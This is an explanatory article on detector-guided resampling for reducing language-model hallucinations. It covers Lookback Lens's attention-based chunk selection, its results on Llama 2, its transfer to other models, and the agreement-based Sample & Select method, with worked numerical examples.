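# Detector-Guided Resampling of Text Chunks During Decoding

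## How a detector can choose between candidate continuations

Detector-guided resampling is a method for reducing false statements in a language model's output without changing the model's parameters. A program samples several candidates for the next short stretch of text, a separate hallucination detector scores them, and the program keeps one and continues from there. The method belongs to a broader practice of sampling extra text and discarding the surplus. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) described a general form in which the scorer measures a quality such as helpfulness. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used a hallucination detector as the scorer and tested the result on Meta's Llama 2 models. *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling* (Li, Channing and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version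 that redraws a stretch until a draft passes the detector.

### Writing one token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it uses the prompt and everything written so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule uses those scores to choose the next token, which is added to the text, and the process repeats. This basic procedure never revises earlier tokens.

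Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, illustrate the step with a vocabulary of only three tokens, a, b and c, which have scores of 3, 2 and 0. Greedy decoding takes the highest scorer, so it picks a every time. Sampling converts the scores into probabilities and then draws at random:

$$q(v) = \frac{\exp(s(v)/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(s(u)/\tau)}$$

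Here $s(v)$ is the score of token $v$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which the user sets. At a temperature of 1, tokens a, b and c get probabilities of about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. At 0.5, a's share rises to 88%, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. At 2, a's share drops to 55% and c's rises to 12%. Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens with top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Chuang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.9 with p at 0.95. Those settings would exclude c in this example, because a and b together have 97% of the probability.

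A factual detail often depends on one or two token choices. Suppose a model is summarising an article about a museum that paid £2.4m for a painting and insured it for £4.2m. After "bought the painting for", the model assigns a probability of 55% to £2.4m and 45% to £4.2m. Greedy decoding always gives the right price, while sampling gives the wrong one 45% of the time. If the probabilities were swapped, greedy decoding would always be wrong, but sampling would still give the right price 45% of the time. Resampling can help in this second case if a detector can tell the correct draft from the incorrect one.

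*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) isolates a class of factual questions on which the greedy answer is wrong but at least one of five sampled answers is correct. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) samples 30 answers to each question and uses a classifier on the model's internal states to pick one. Accuracy rose on every task examined, in some cases by 30 to 40 points where the model had mostly answered wrongly or had split between two competing answers. The paper presents this as a way to diagnose the model rather than to correct it, and it covers short answers, where right and wrong are easy to separate.

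Random sampling can also reduce accuracy before a detector is applied. In *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024) had people check a fine-tuned model's image descriptions, and 83% of the factual content was accurate at temperature 0 compared with 75% at temperature 1. In *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses*, Malon and Zhu (2024) found a much smaller difference in news summaries, where greedy decoding and top-p sampling scored within 0.03 of each other on an automatic consistency measure and neither was ahead throughout. In the first setting, a detector choosing among samples at temperature 1 would have to raise accuracy by eight percentage points just to match greedy decoding.

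### Hallucinations and detectors

A hallucination is text that is false, or that the supplied source or image does not support. Chuang and colleagues use the term contextual hallucination only for a statement that the document in the prompt does not support even though the document contains the needed facts, as with the wrong price above. A closed-book hallucination is a false statement that the model makes from memory, with no document supplied. A detector can check for contextual hallucinations against the document, but for closed-book ones it can use only the model's own behaviour unless it is connected to a search engine.

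A detector is any classifier or score that estimates whether a stretch of text is hallucinated. Some detectors are entailment models, which estimate whether a source supports a statement. Others are classifiers trained on labelled examples to spot hallucinations from the language model's internal states or, like *Lookback Lens*, from its attention weights, which set how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. A third kind draws several samples and measures how far they agree. Malon and Zhu adopt the reasoning behind this method, which is that invented details differ from sample to sample while true ones tend to recur.

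Agreement between candidates works well on easy facts. In *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models Using Diversion Decoding* (2026), a model asked for the capital of France still answers Paris when it has to take a different route to the answer. Agreement is misleading when the model repeats an error just as reliably. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* puts these "confident errors" in a separate class, in which at least four of five samples repeat the wrong greedy answer and none is correct.

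For long text, the probabilities a model already computes don't seem to be an adequate substitute for a separate detector. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) split long answers into single claims and checked each with Google Search. It found that output probability and entropy (how evenly the probability spreads over the possible tokens) did not separate correct claims from incorrect ones reliably better than guessing.

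The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen clean item (one without hallucinations) above a randomly chosen hallucinated one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and guessing scores 50%. AUROC is convenient because it needs no cut-off between pass and fail, but it usually pools items from many different prompts. For resampling, the detector must correctly rank several drafts that continue the same text. A detector could earn a good AUROC by recognising which articles are hard to summarise and still be useless for choosing between two drafts of one sentence.

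*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether a classifier on a model's internal states can pick a right answer from four samples. On 39 questions whose samples included both right and wrong answers, the classifier picked a right one 34 times, against 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it had hit the token limit, was right 35 times. When the author removed this shortcut by requiring four properly finished answers, the classifier was right on 27 of 32 questions and the surface selector on 24, too small a difference to be conclusive with so few questions.

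Detector accuracy also varies a good deal by task. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) compares detectors sentence by sentence using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. LettuceDetect scored 0.84 on questions about a supplied document and 0.34 on a set of biographies. GPT-5-mini, with reasoning and an optimised prompt, scored 0.64 on the questions and 0.79 on the biographies. No detector led on every dataset, so a resampling result for one detector on one task is fairly weak evidence of how another combination would perform.

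### The loop

In what follows, a chunk is the stretch of text that the system samples and judges in one go. It may be a fixed number of tokens, a phrase or a sentence. A candidate is one of the alternative continuations for the same chunk, and k is the number of candidates per chunk. The general procedure runs like this:

1. Start from the accepted text, which is the prompt plus every chunk kept so far.
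2. Sample k candidates for the next chunk, each independently from that same point.
3. Score every candidate with the detector.
4. Append one candidate to the accepted text and discard the others.
5. Repeat from the longer text until the model ends its answer or reaches a length limit.

Step 4 comes in two versions. Selection samples a fixed number of candidates and keeps the one with the best score, $C^* = \arg\max_j F(C_j)$, where $F$ is the detector and $C_j$ is the j-th candidate. Rejection samples until a candidate's score passes a threshold or the allowed attempts run out. If no candidate passes, it needs a fallback, which can be to keep the highest-scoring candidate, leave the sentence out, or stop. Papers use these terms inconsistently. For example, Gunjal and colleagues call their method "rejection sampling" although it keeps the best of a fixed number of candidates, which is selection.

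The museum story shows how the two can part ways. The accepted text is "The museum bought the painting for", the article adds that a public appeal raised the money, and the model produces three candidates in this order (the scores are invented, and a higher score means more likely clean):

| Order | Candidate | Detector score | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £4.2m after a public appeal | 0.18 | hallucinated |
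| 2 | a substantial sum after a public appeal | 0.86 | clean, but without the price |
| 3 | £2.4m after a public appeal | 0.93 | clean |

Selection with k = 3 scores all of them and appends the third. Rejection with a threshold of 0.8 discards the first, accepts the second and never draws the third. This saves a third of the sampling, but the reader doesn't get the price. Now suppose that the model had drawn only wrong prices, with scores of 0.18, 0.25 and 0.31. Selection would append the last of these without flagging a problem, while rejection would go to its fallback, so the system would at least register that something was wrong. Neither could supply the right price. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, where the detector cannot repair the error if no sampled candidate is correct.

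A similar mistake occurred in a real news summary, where Llama 2 with greedy decoding produced a sum of $100m (£64m) that appears nowhere in the article. The detector gave low scores to the chunks with such errors, and detector-guided decoding avoided them.

Gunjal and colleagues first trained a detector with two classes, accurate and inaccurate. It gave very high scores to subjective commentary about an image, which is hard to get wrong, so choosing candidates by that score would have favoured those with more commentary and less description. They then moved to a detector with a separate class for commentary. Any system that rewards the absence of errors tends to favour less informative text to some degree, so a lower hallucination rate means little without a check on how much information the output retains.

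Selection only requires the detector to rank the candidates at hand correctly, whereas rejection requires scores that are comparable across sentences, because it applies the same threshold to all of them. A candidate that passes the threshold may still have the problem the detector is meant to catch. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), a classifier on internal states judged 20 sampled answers per trivia question from Llama 3.1 8B. It passed 80% of the answers, but only 64% of those were correct.

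### How much text to judge at once

The obvious approach is to choose among whole answers. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 or 64 complete image descriptions from the model InstructBLIP and kept the one with the best average sentence score. Accurate content rose from 71% under greedy decoding to 82% with 16 descriptions and 87% with 64. Sampling 64 descriptions cut hallucinations by 55% compared with greedy decoding. Returns diminished quickly, and the researchers judged the method too slow for practical use.

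Whole answers mix good and bad sentences, and a selector has to take each answer as a package. Choosing chunk by chunk lets it combine the good parts. With eight candidates per choice and an answer of four sentences, both approaches generate 32 sentences, but choosing between whole answers compares only eight, while choosing sentence by sentence can end at any of 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) makes the same point for blocks of any length, and *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) finds that choosing among n drafts becomes inefficient as the block gets longer.

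Choosing text block by block can match or beat choosing among whole answers while using fewer candidates, though the experiments measured general qualities, not truthfulness. Mudgal and colleagues matched the reward of whole-answer selection with up to ten times fewer candidates. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025), choosing among four candidates per 16-token block beat choosing among 16 full responses.

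An early error can also carry over into later text, which Li and colleagues describe as hallucination "snowballing". For example, a summary that wrongly includes the figure £4.2m may then call the purchase a record. If the detector catches the error at once, the next sentence follows a correct one. Factuality improved less when Malon and Zhu instead generated full answers and picked sentences from them afterwards, without regenerating from the chosen text.

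A single token gives a detector too little context to choose between candidates. A "4" could begin the wrong price or the number of years a sale took, and no detector can tell which. Attention-based detectors cannot separate single-token candidates at all. Chuang and colleagues point out that all the possible next tokens at a given step share the same attention pattern, so they would all get the same score. *Listen to the Layers* (2026), which scores candidates by disagreement among the model's middle layers, likewise generates spans of tokens to give the decoder more context.

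Short chunks remain hard to judge even where scoring them is possible. Chuang and colleagues measured AUROC on summaries twice, first on spans that an annotator had already marked as wholly clean or hallucinated, then on windows of eight tokens, which can contain a bit of both:

| Detector | Marked spans | Eight-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 76.6% | 57.1% |
| Classifier on hidden states (layer 28) | 83.6% | 57.7% |
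| Classifier on attention (*Lookback Lens*) | 85.3% | 66.1% |

Both classifiers had been trained on question answering, so part of the weakness comes from the change of task. But decoding has no marked spans, and the right-hand column is closer to the conditions a detector faces there.

Frequent choosing has one more price, which is drift from the way the model normally writes. Mudgal and colleagues track it with KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and give an upper bound for selection:

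$$\left(\ln K - \frac{K-1}{K}\right) \times \text{number of blocks}$$

Choosing once among eight whole summaries can add at most 1.2 nats of KL divergence from the base model. Choosing among eight candidates for each eight-token chunk of a 64-token summary raises that limit to 9.6, close to the value of 10 beyond which outputs reportedly show significant signs of overfitting to the scorer. The actual divergence may be well below this limit, but a weak detector that chooses often can repeatedly steer the text towards whatever it happens to score highly. Chuang and colleagues used eight-token chunks for their main results, while Malon and Zhu used full sentences.

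## Lookback Lens: choosing eight-token chunks by where the model attends

Lookback Lens starts from the hypothesis that contextual hallucinations, in which a model misreports a document in its prompt, depend on how much attention the model gives the document compared with the words it has just written. Chuang and colleagues expressed that balance as a number, trained a small classifier on it, and used the classifier to choose among eight candidates for every eight-token chunk. They tested the method on the chat versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, so the results are for an old generation of models.

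### The lookback ratio

Llama 2, like other transformers, has a stack of layers, each with several attention heads. Before the model predicts a token, every head assigns a weight to each earlier token in the prompt and the answer so far. Each head's weights add up to 1, and a token with a larger weight has more influence on that head's output. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it computes 1,024 sets of weights for each token it writes.

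Suppose the prompt has $N$ tokens and the model is about to write token $t$ of its answer. For any one head, let $a_i$ be the weight on token $i$. The method takes the average weight on the context (the prompt) and the average weight on the new tokens (the answer so far):

$$m_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_N}{N} \qquad m_{\text{answer}} = \frac{a_{N+1} + \dots + a_{N+t-1}}{t-1}$$

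The lookback ratio is the context's part of the total:

$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{m_{\text{prompt}}}{m_{\text{prompt}} + m_{\text{answer}}}$$

The ratio runs from 0 to 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens has a ratio of 0.5. Because the formula uses averages, a long article does not dominate a short answer just by having more tokens. But the averaging also makes the ratio drift as the answer grows. If a head always puts 80% of its weight on a 500-token article and 20% on the answer, its ratio is 0.07 after 10 tokens of answer and 0.44 after 100. The drift does little harm in selection, where all eight candidates start from the same position. It could matter for rejection, where one threshold applies throughout the answer.

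To score a chunk, the program lists the ratios of all heads in one vector for each token, 1,024 numbers in the 7B model, and averages the vectors over the tokens of the chunk. A logistic regression then turns the averaged vector $\bar{\mathbf{v}}$ into an estimated probability that the chunk is clean:

$$P(\text{clean}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \bar{\mathbf{v}} + b)$$

Training sets one weight per head (the vector $\mathbf{w}$) and a constant $b$, and $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1.

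The museum story from earlier can show the arithmetic, with invented values. Suppose the article has 28 tokens, each word is one token, and the model has only two heads. The accepted text is "The museum bought the painting for", and the two candidates are "£2.4m after", which is right, and "£4.2m after", which is wrong. When the model predicts "after", the answer has seven tokens, ending with the price. When the price is £2.4m, head A puts 80% of its weight on the article and 20% on the answer. The average weights per token are 0.8/28 and 0.2/7, both about 0.029, so the ratio is 0.50. When the price is £4.2m, head A splits its weight equally between the article and the answer. The averages are 0.5/28 = 0.018 and 0.5/7 = 0.071, and the ratio falls to 0.20.

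| Lookback ratio | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the price (either candidate) | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Predicting "after", following £2.4m | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Predicting "after", following £4.2m | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Average for "£2.4m after" | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Average for "£4.2m after" | 0.30 | 0.35 |

If the classifier has a weight of 10 for head A, −5 for head B and a constant of −2, the right candidate scores 4.5 − 1.5 − 2 = 1.0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. The wrong one scores 3.0 − 1.75 − 2 = −0.75, or a probability of 0.32, so the program appends "£2.4m after".

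The top row of the table shows why the method cannot rank single tokens. With one-token chunks, both candidates would score 0.62, because the choice of price does not affect attention until the next step, when the price has become part of the text.

The same timing limits longer chunks. In a chunk of eight tokens, the first of the eight ratios for each head is identical across all candidates. The eighth token has no effect on the score, because it could only change the attention at the ninth step. If that token is a wrong price and the chunk is selected, the next eight candidates all continue from the error.

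Like head B, some heads in the real classifier have negative weights. More attention to the document went with accurate text for some heads, as the hypothesis predicts, but for others, more attention to the model's own words did. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that the first group keeps the answer tied to the source and the second keeps it consistent with itself. On summaries, a classifier trained on question answering reached an AUROC of 85.3% with all heads, but only 75.4% with the 100 most positive heads and 74.4% with the 100 most negative. The 100 heads with the largest weights of either sign reached 82.8%, and the top ten reached 71.2%. No block of four layers matched the whole network, though the middle layers came closest.

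### Training data and detection accuracy

Chuang and colleagues had LLaMA-2-7B-Chat summarise 1,000 news articles from CNN/DM, a collection of CNN and Daily Mail stories, and answer 2,655 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Each question came with three documents, with the one containing the answer between two irrelevant ones. The model used greedy decoding and wrote at most 256 tokens per response. OpenAI's GPT-4o then checked every response against its source and marked the false parts. It judged 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers correct.

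The researchers considered an existing dataset, HaluEval. Its makers prompted GPT-3.5 to write hallucinated examples and contrasted them with clean responses from a different source. The researchers worried that a classifier would learn to tell the two sources apart rather than spot errors. They also expected attention weights to mean more when the model is processing its own text.

Three people reviewed each of GPT-4o's verdicts on 70 summaries, and a majority rejected only two. On 50 question-answering examples, a majority rejected three. The summary reviewers could see GPT-4o's verdicts, so they probably agreed with them more often than if they had labelled the summaries independently.

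The researchers trained and tested the classifier on the two kinds of text already described, marked spans and eight-token windows. A window counts as hallucinated if any part of it overlaps a marked error. The AUROC figures for Lookback Lens depend on both the kind of span and the task:

| Trained on | Tested on | Marked spans | Eight-token windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Held-out summaries | 88.8% | 85.3% |
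| Summaries | Question answering | 82.0% | 66.0% |
| Question answering | Held-out answers | 91.2% | 87.1% |
| Question answering | Summaries | 85.3% | 66.1% |

Short windows lowered the score by about four points when the task stayed the same, but by 16 to 19 points when it changed. The weak score of 66% therefore comes from the combination of short windows and an unfamiliar task. A team that can label a thousand or so examples of its own task has reason to expect a score closer to 85%.

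Classifiers trained on hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, were more sensitive to a change of task than Lookback Lens. They beat it on windows from their training task, with AUROCs of 95% to 97%, but fell to between 56% and 59% on a different task. A classifier that combined four layers, with 16,384 features instead of 1,024, still reached only about 59%. The hidden-state classifiers appear to learn a good deal about the particular training texts, and a lookback ratio contains less of that information.

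### Guided decoding

For the decoding experiments, Chuang and colleagues used a detector trained only on the CNN/DM summaries. At each step, the detector's only role was to choose one of eight candidate chunks, each eight tokens long.

They tested it on three tasks. On XSum, the model wrote very short summaries of news articles, and GPT-4o judged whether each of 1,000 summaries contained anything the article did not support. On Natural Questions, a response was correct if it contained an accepted answer. On MT-Bench, which consists of two-turn conversations, GPT-4o scored from 1 to 10 how faithful the model's second reply was to the conversation so far. The researchers excluded the maths questions from this score, leaving 50 questions.

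| Method | XSum (% correct) | Natural Questions (% correct) | MT-Bench faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 49.0 | 71.2 | 6.08 |
| Lookback Lens | 58.6 | 74.2 | 6.27 |
| Entailment model, about 731,000 training examples | 59.0 | 74.2 | 6.12 |
| Entailment model, trained on the CNN/DM summaries | 44.1 | 72.5 | 5.72 |
| Hidden states, layer 32 | 48.3 | 73.9 | 5.49 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | 48.9 | 73.0 | 5.71 |
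| Hidden states, layer 24 | 47.5 | 73.9 | 5.65 |

Lookback Lens raised accuracy on XSum by 9.6 percentage points. It cut the number of hallucinated summaries from 510 to 414 (18.8%), so about four in ten still contained an error. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose by 3 points. All these scores come from a single run because, the researchers say, their computing power was limited. Assuming the guided and greedy runs are independent samples, the XSum gap is more than four times its standard error and the Natural Questions gap about two and a half times. The MT-Bench gain of 0.19 on 50 questions is too small to be strong evidence of improvement. A separate MT-Bench score for general quality stayed at 5.10, which is some evidence that the method did not make the replies worse in other ways.

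The news summary with the invented $100m, mentioned earlier, shows how the detector scored candidates. The article was about Beyoncé topping a Forbes list of earnings and reported that her concerts brought in an average of $2.4m per city. At the start of the summary, a candidate about the biggest year of her career scored 0.99, one about her first place on the list scored 0.97, and one with estimated earnings of $30m scored 0.65. Later, after the $2.4m figure, two candidates giving totals of $80m and $100m scored 0.12 and 0.05, and the program chose one about endorsement deals and a surprise album, which scored 0.94.

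The $30m candidate would have passed a threshold of 0.5, so a system that took the first candidate to pass could have kept it. Selection avoided it because other candidates scored better. The finished summary gives no total for her earnings. GPT-4o was instructed to count a summary as false only if it contained incorrect or unsupported information, so leaving out a figure was not penalized. The paper does not measure how much information the XSum summaries kept, and some of the 9.6 points may come from summaries that claim less.

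GPT-4o labelled the detector's training data and also judged the XSum summaries with the same prompt, so the detector may have learned GPT-4o's habits as a judge along with real signs of error. I don't think this explains most of the gain, because the large entailment model was trained on different data, which GPT-4o hadn't labelled, and did just as well.

 

### How much of the gain comes from the detector

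Sampling eight candidates per chunk might help even with an uninformative detector, and the experiments have no control run that picks a candidate at random. The hidden-state classifiers are a rough substitute because they ran in the same loop, also with eight candidates per chunk. Their XSum scores of 47.5% to 48.9% were no better than greedy decoding's 49.0%, so sampling alone does not explain Lookback Lens's improvement on XSum.

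The evidence is weaker for Natural Questions. Every detector improved on greedy decoding by 1.3 to 3.0 points, including classifiers that were not far above chance on windows from that task. Lookback Lens beat two of the three hidden-state classifiers by 0.3 points, or about eight of 2,655 questions. It isn't clear why such poor detectors should help, but a run that chose chunks at random might have shown that much of the gain has little to do with detection.

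The large entailment model matched Lookback Lens on both tasks, and its 0.4-point lead on XSum amounts to four summaries. But it was trained on roughly 700 times as much data. When the researchers trained their own entailment model on the 1,000 CNN/DM summaries, XSum accuracy dropped to 44.1%, below greedy decoding. Lookback Lens therefore gets the same result from far fewer labels. The advantage of the entailment model is that it needs only text, so it can check the output of any model. Lookback Lens needs the attention weights, which companies that sell access to closed models generally keep private.

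Detection scores on short windows were a poor guide to which detector would work in the loop:

| Detector | AUROC, CNN/DM summary windows | Change on XSum | AUROC, Natural Questions windows | Change on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, layer 28 | 95.2% | −0.1 | 58.8% | +1.8 |
| Lookback Lens | 85.3% | +9.6 | 66.0% | +3.0 |
| Large entailment model | 57.1% | +10.0 | 61.8% | +3.0 |

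On summaries the order is completely reversed. Part of the reason is that the two classifiers were trained on other CNN/DM summaries but not on XSum, and the hidden-state classifier seems not to have transferred well. But that doesn't explain why an entailment model with an AUROC of 57.1% produced the largest gain. A possible cause is the reverse of the pooling problem described earlier. A detector can do badly across many articles and still rank eight continuations of one text well. Running detectors in the loop on a sample of the real task is a better way to choose one for resampling than comparing AUROCs.

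### Chunk length

Chuang and colleagues repeated the experiment with chunks of 4 and 16 tokens. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

| Detector | XSum, 4 tokens | XSum, 8 | XSum, 16 | Natural Questions, 4 tokens | Natural Questions, 8 | Natural Questions, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 53.2 | 58.6 | 57.7 | 75.4 | 74.2 | 74.3 |
| Large entailment model | 57.3 | 59.0 | 62.1 | 73.7 | 74.2 | 74.4 |
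| Hidden states, layer 24 | 47.6 | 47.5 | 51.2 | 75.0 | 73.9 | 72.5 |

The researchers concluded that the improvements are consistent enough that the chunk size does not need careful tuning. That seems fair for Natural Questions, where Lookback Lens's results varied by only 1.2 points across chunk sizes. But on XSum, four-token chunks gained 4.2 points, less than half the gain from eight-token chunks. One possible cause is that a quarter of the ratios in a four-token chunk are identical for all candidates, compared with an eighth in an eight-token chunk. Natural Questions did not show the same effect, so this is at best part of the explanation.

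The entailment model kept improving with chunk length on both tasks, and its 62.1% on XSum with 16-token chunks is the best XSum result for the 7B model. Sixteen tokens are more likely than eight to contain a full statement, which is what an entailment model checks.

The main comparison used eight candidates, one temperature and one top-p setting. The study did not vary the number of candidates, so its results cannot show whether four would have been nearly as good or 16 noticeably better.

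### Limits the researchers acknowledged

Chuang and colleagues describe guided decoding as a preliminary approach and as a robustness test of the detector. They acknowledge that it depends on at least one of the eight candidates being correct and that it takes longer. The classifier adds almost no time, but sampling the extra candidates does. Each example took 20 to 30 seconds with the 7B model and 40 to 60 seconds with the 13B model on A6000 and V100 graphics cards. They don't report how long greedy decoding took for comparison. The detector also needs 1,000 to 2,000 labelled examples, a modest requirement given that having GPT-4o label the 1,000 CNN/DM summaries cost about $12.

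The first author has since argued in his doctoral thesis, *Towards Factual and Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Chuang, 2026), that detection is not enough, because a reader has to check everything even if only 1% of the output is hallucinated. His later work trains models to cite the sentences that support each statement, so that checking is quicker.

### Moving the detector to other models

A classifier trained on one model's attention heads cannot be applied directly to another model. LLaMA-2-13B-Chat has 1,600 heads, and none corresponds obviously to a particular head in the 7B model. Chuang and colleagues ran both models over the same text, written by the 7B model, and fitted a linear regression to estimate the 7B model's ratios from the 13B model's. They could then apply the 7B classifier to the 13B model without retraining it.

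Transferring the detector from the 7B model to the 13B model reduced its accuracy. On marked spans from summaries, a question-answering detector trained on the 13B model had an AUROC of 84.0%, compared with 73.5% for one transferred from the 7B model. On eight-token windows the gap was much smaller, 60.4% against 58.8%, mainly because even the detector trained on the 13B model was weak there.

Chuang gives the decoding results for the 13B model:

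| Method | XSum | Natural Questions, detector trained on the same task | Natural Questions, detector trained on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 52.9 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| Detector trained on the 13B model | 57.9 | 75.6 | 74.8 |
| Detector carried over from the 7B model | 56.1 | 76.4 | 73.7 |

The transferred detector improved XSum by 3.2 points, about a third of the gain on the 7B model. The 13B model's own detector gained 5.0 points, so the transfer did not cause most of the shortfall. On Natural Questions, the transferred detector helped when trained on questions from the same dataset but did slightly worse than greedy decoding when trained on summaries. The large entailment model, which needs no mapping, reached 59.6% on XSum and 74.4% on Natural Questions.

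Both of these models are Llama 2 models, and transfer between model families has been much worse. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) compared the lookback ratios of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads, on the same hallucinated token. The signal was strong in both models but in different heads, and the correlation between heads in matching positions was only 0.04. They then trained detectors on five models and tested them on a sixth, rotating through Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models. The lookback detector averaged an AUROC of 51.5%, close to chance. Aligning the heads first raised it to 57.1%, still below the 59.8% from the models' own token probabilities. Their own detector, LEMON, whose output doesn't depend on the order of the heads, averaged 69.4%.

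These tests show only that a classifier trained on one model's attention heads does not work on another's, so newer models may still have the lookback signal. *COMPASS* (Sahay, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate classifier for each model on a feature similar to the lookback ratio, the share of a head's total attention that falls on the document. On held-out examples, AUROC ranged from 79% to 95% across four datasets for Qwen-2.5-7B, and was 91% for Mistral-7B on the one dataset tested. For the two Llama 2 models it was 86% and 87%. The classifiers were trained and tested on the same datasets, which is easier than testing on new ones, and Qwen-2.5 is no longer a recent model. Still, the signal seems to exist outside Llama 2, though using it requires labeled data for each model.

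Long documents may also be an obstacle. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested a different attention-based detector, ReDeEP, on a benchmark with long contexts, and ReDeEP could not process 14% to 22% of the responses. Lookback Lens should be less demanding because it needs only the attention weights for the token the model is predicting, but its question-answering tests used only three documents per question.

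Sahay and colleagues also replaced the resampling. Their method, COMPASS, changes the attention directly, which Chuang and colleagues had suggested could be faster than sampling eight candidates. When the classifier estimates a high risk of hallucination, COMPASS increases selected heads' attention to the document, and the model continues to write a single draft. Hallucination rates fell by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points compared with the unmodified models. The paper lists Lookback Lens decoding as a baseline, but its results table has no figures for it, so it remains open whether changing attention can match choosing among candidates on accuracy.

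## Sample & Select: choosing each sentence by agreement among samples

Lookback Lens needs labelled examples and access to the model's attention weights. Sample & Select, which Malon and Zhu introduced in 2024, needs neither, because it uses agreement among the candidates as the detector. It samples several versions of the next sentence and keeps the one whose words recur most often in the others. Malon and Zhu tested it on news summaries by Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, both now old models.

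### The procedure

The program samples five continuations of the accepted text, each up to the end of one sentence, using top-p sampling with p at 0.9. For every token in a candidate, it counts how many of the samples contain that token. The candidate's score is the average count:

$$F(s_i) = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[w_i^j \in s_k]$$

Here $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the sampled sentences, $m_i$ is the number of tokens in sentence $i$, and $w_i^j$ is its $j$-th token. The last term is 1 if sentence $k$ contains that token and 0 if it doesn't. The sum includes the sentence itself, which adds 1 to every score and so doesn't change the ranking. With five samples, the score runs from 1 (no shared tokens) to 5 (every token occurs in every sample).

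A parser then checks each candidate for a subject and a verb, and any candidate missing either scores zero. The program appends the highest-scoring candidate to the summary and repeats the loop. If no candidate passes the grammar check, the program can abandon the summary, but it has no other fallback.

The summary also ends after the current sentence if any of the five samples ends there. This makes an early end fairly likely. If each sample had a 20% chance of stopping at a given point, at least one of the five would do so 67% of the time. In Malon and Zhu's tests, the summaries were 5% to 25% shorter than those from plain top-p sampling, for both models on both datasets.

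For a small example, take the museum story again, with "The museum has a new painting" as the accepted text and £2.4m as the right price. To keep the arithmetic short, the program draws four samples and treats each word or price as one token:

| | Sampled sentence | Samples containing each token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The museum paid £2.4m for it | 3, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2.67 |
| 2 | The museum bought it for £2.4m | 3, 3, 1, 3, 3, 2 | 2.50 |
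| 3 | The museum paid £4.2m for it | 3, 3, 2, 1, 3, 3 | 2.50 |
| 4 | A record £3m | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00, then 0 for lack of a verb |

Sentence 1 wins, and its price is correct. Sentence 2 is also correct but only ties with sentence 3, which is wrong, because the score penalises the unusual verb "bought" as much as the wrong price. The score also favours vague text. If sentence 1 had been "The museum paid for it", it would have scored 2.80 and won without giving a price.

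Malon and Zhu acknowledge that the method is sensitive to how the program splits text into tokens. If the program split numbers into single digits, £2.4m and £4.2m would consist of the same tokens, and sentences 1 and 3 would tie.

### Why agreement can replace a trained detector

The method relies on the tendency of invented details to vary from sample to sample. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) explain this in *SelfCheckGPT* with the prompts "Lionel Messi is a" and "John Smith is a". Messi is famous enough that the model is likely to put most of its probability on "footballer". For John Smith, the probability spreads over many professions, so repeated samples will probably name different ones.

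This works better when the errors differ from each other. Suppose the model gives the right price in 55% of samples, and the program draws five and keeps the most common price. If the wrong prices are all different, the program picks the right one whenever at least two samples contain it, which happens 87% of the time. If the wrong prices are all £4.2m, it picks the right one 59% of the time, barely better than the 55% from a single sample.

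If the model instead gives £4.2m in 55% of samples and the right price in 45%, the vote is right only 41% of the time, which is worse than a single sample. In the museum table, changing the price in sentence 2 to £4.2m would make sentence 3 the winner. The score doesn't compare candidates with the article, so nothing else in the method would catch the error. Such errors are also hard for other agreement-based detectors to catch. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Too Consistent to Detect* that one of these detectors did about as badly as guessing on errors that a model repeated in every sample.

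Voting among samples on a single detail helps little when greedy decoding would already get that detail right. Voting on full sentences helps more, because the most probable opening words can lead to an error that most samples avoid.

### Results on news summaries

Malon and Zhu tested the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on 175 articles from CNN/DM and 175 from XSum, all from the test set of FRANK, a benchmark of factual errors in summaries. They used two automatic measures. SummaC scores each sentence against the article with an entailment model, and QAFactEval generates questions from the summary and checks whether the article gives the same answers.

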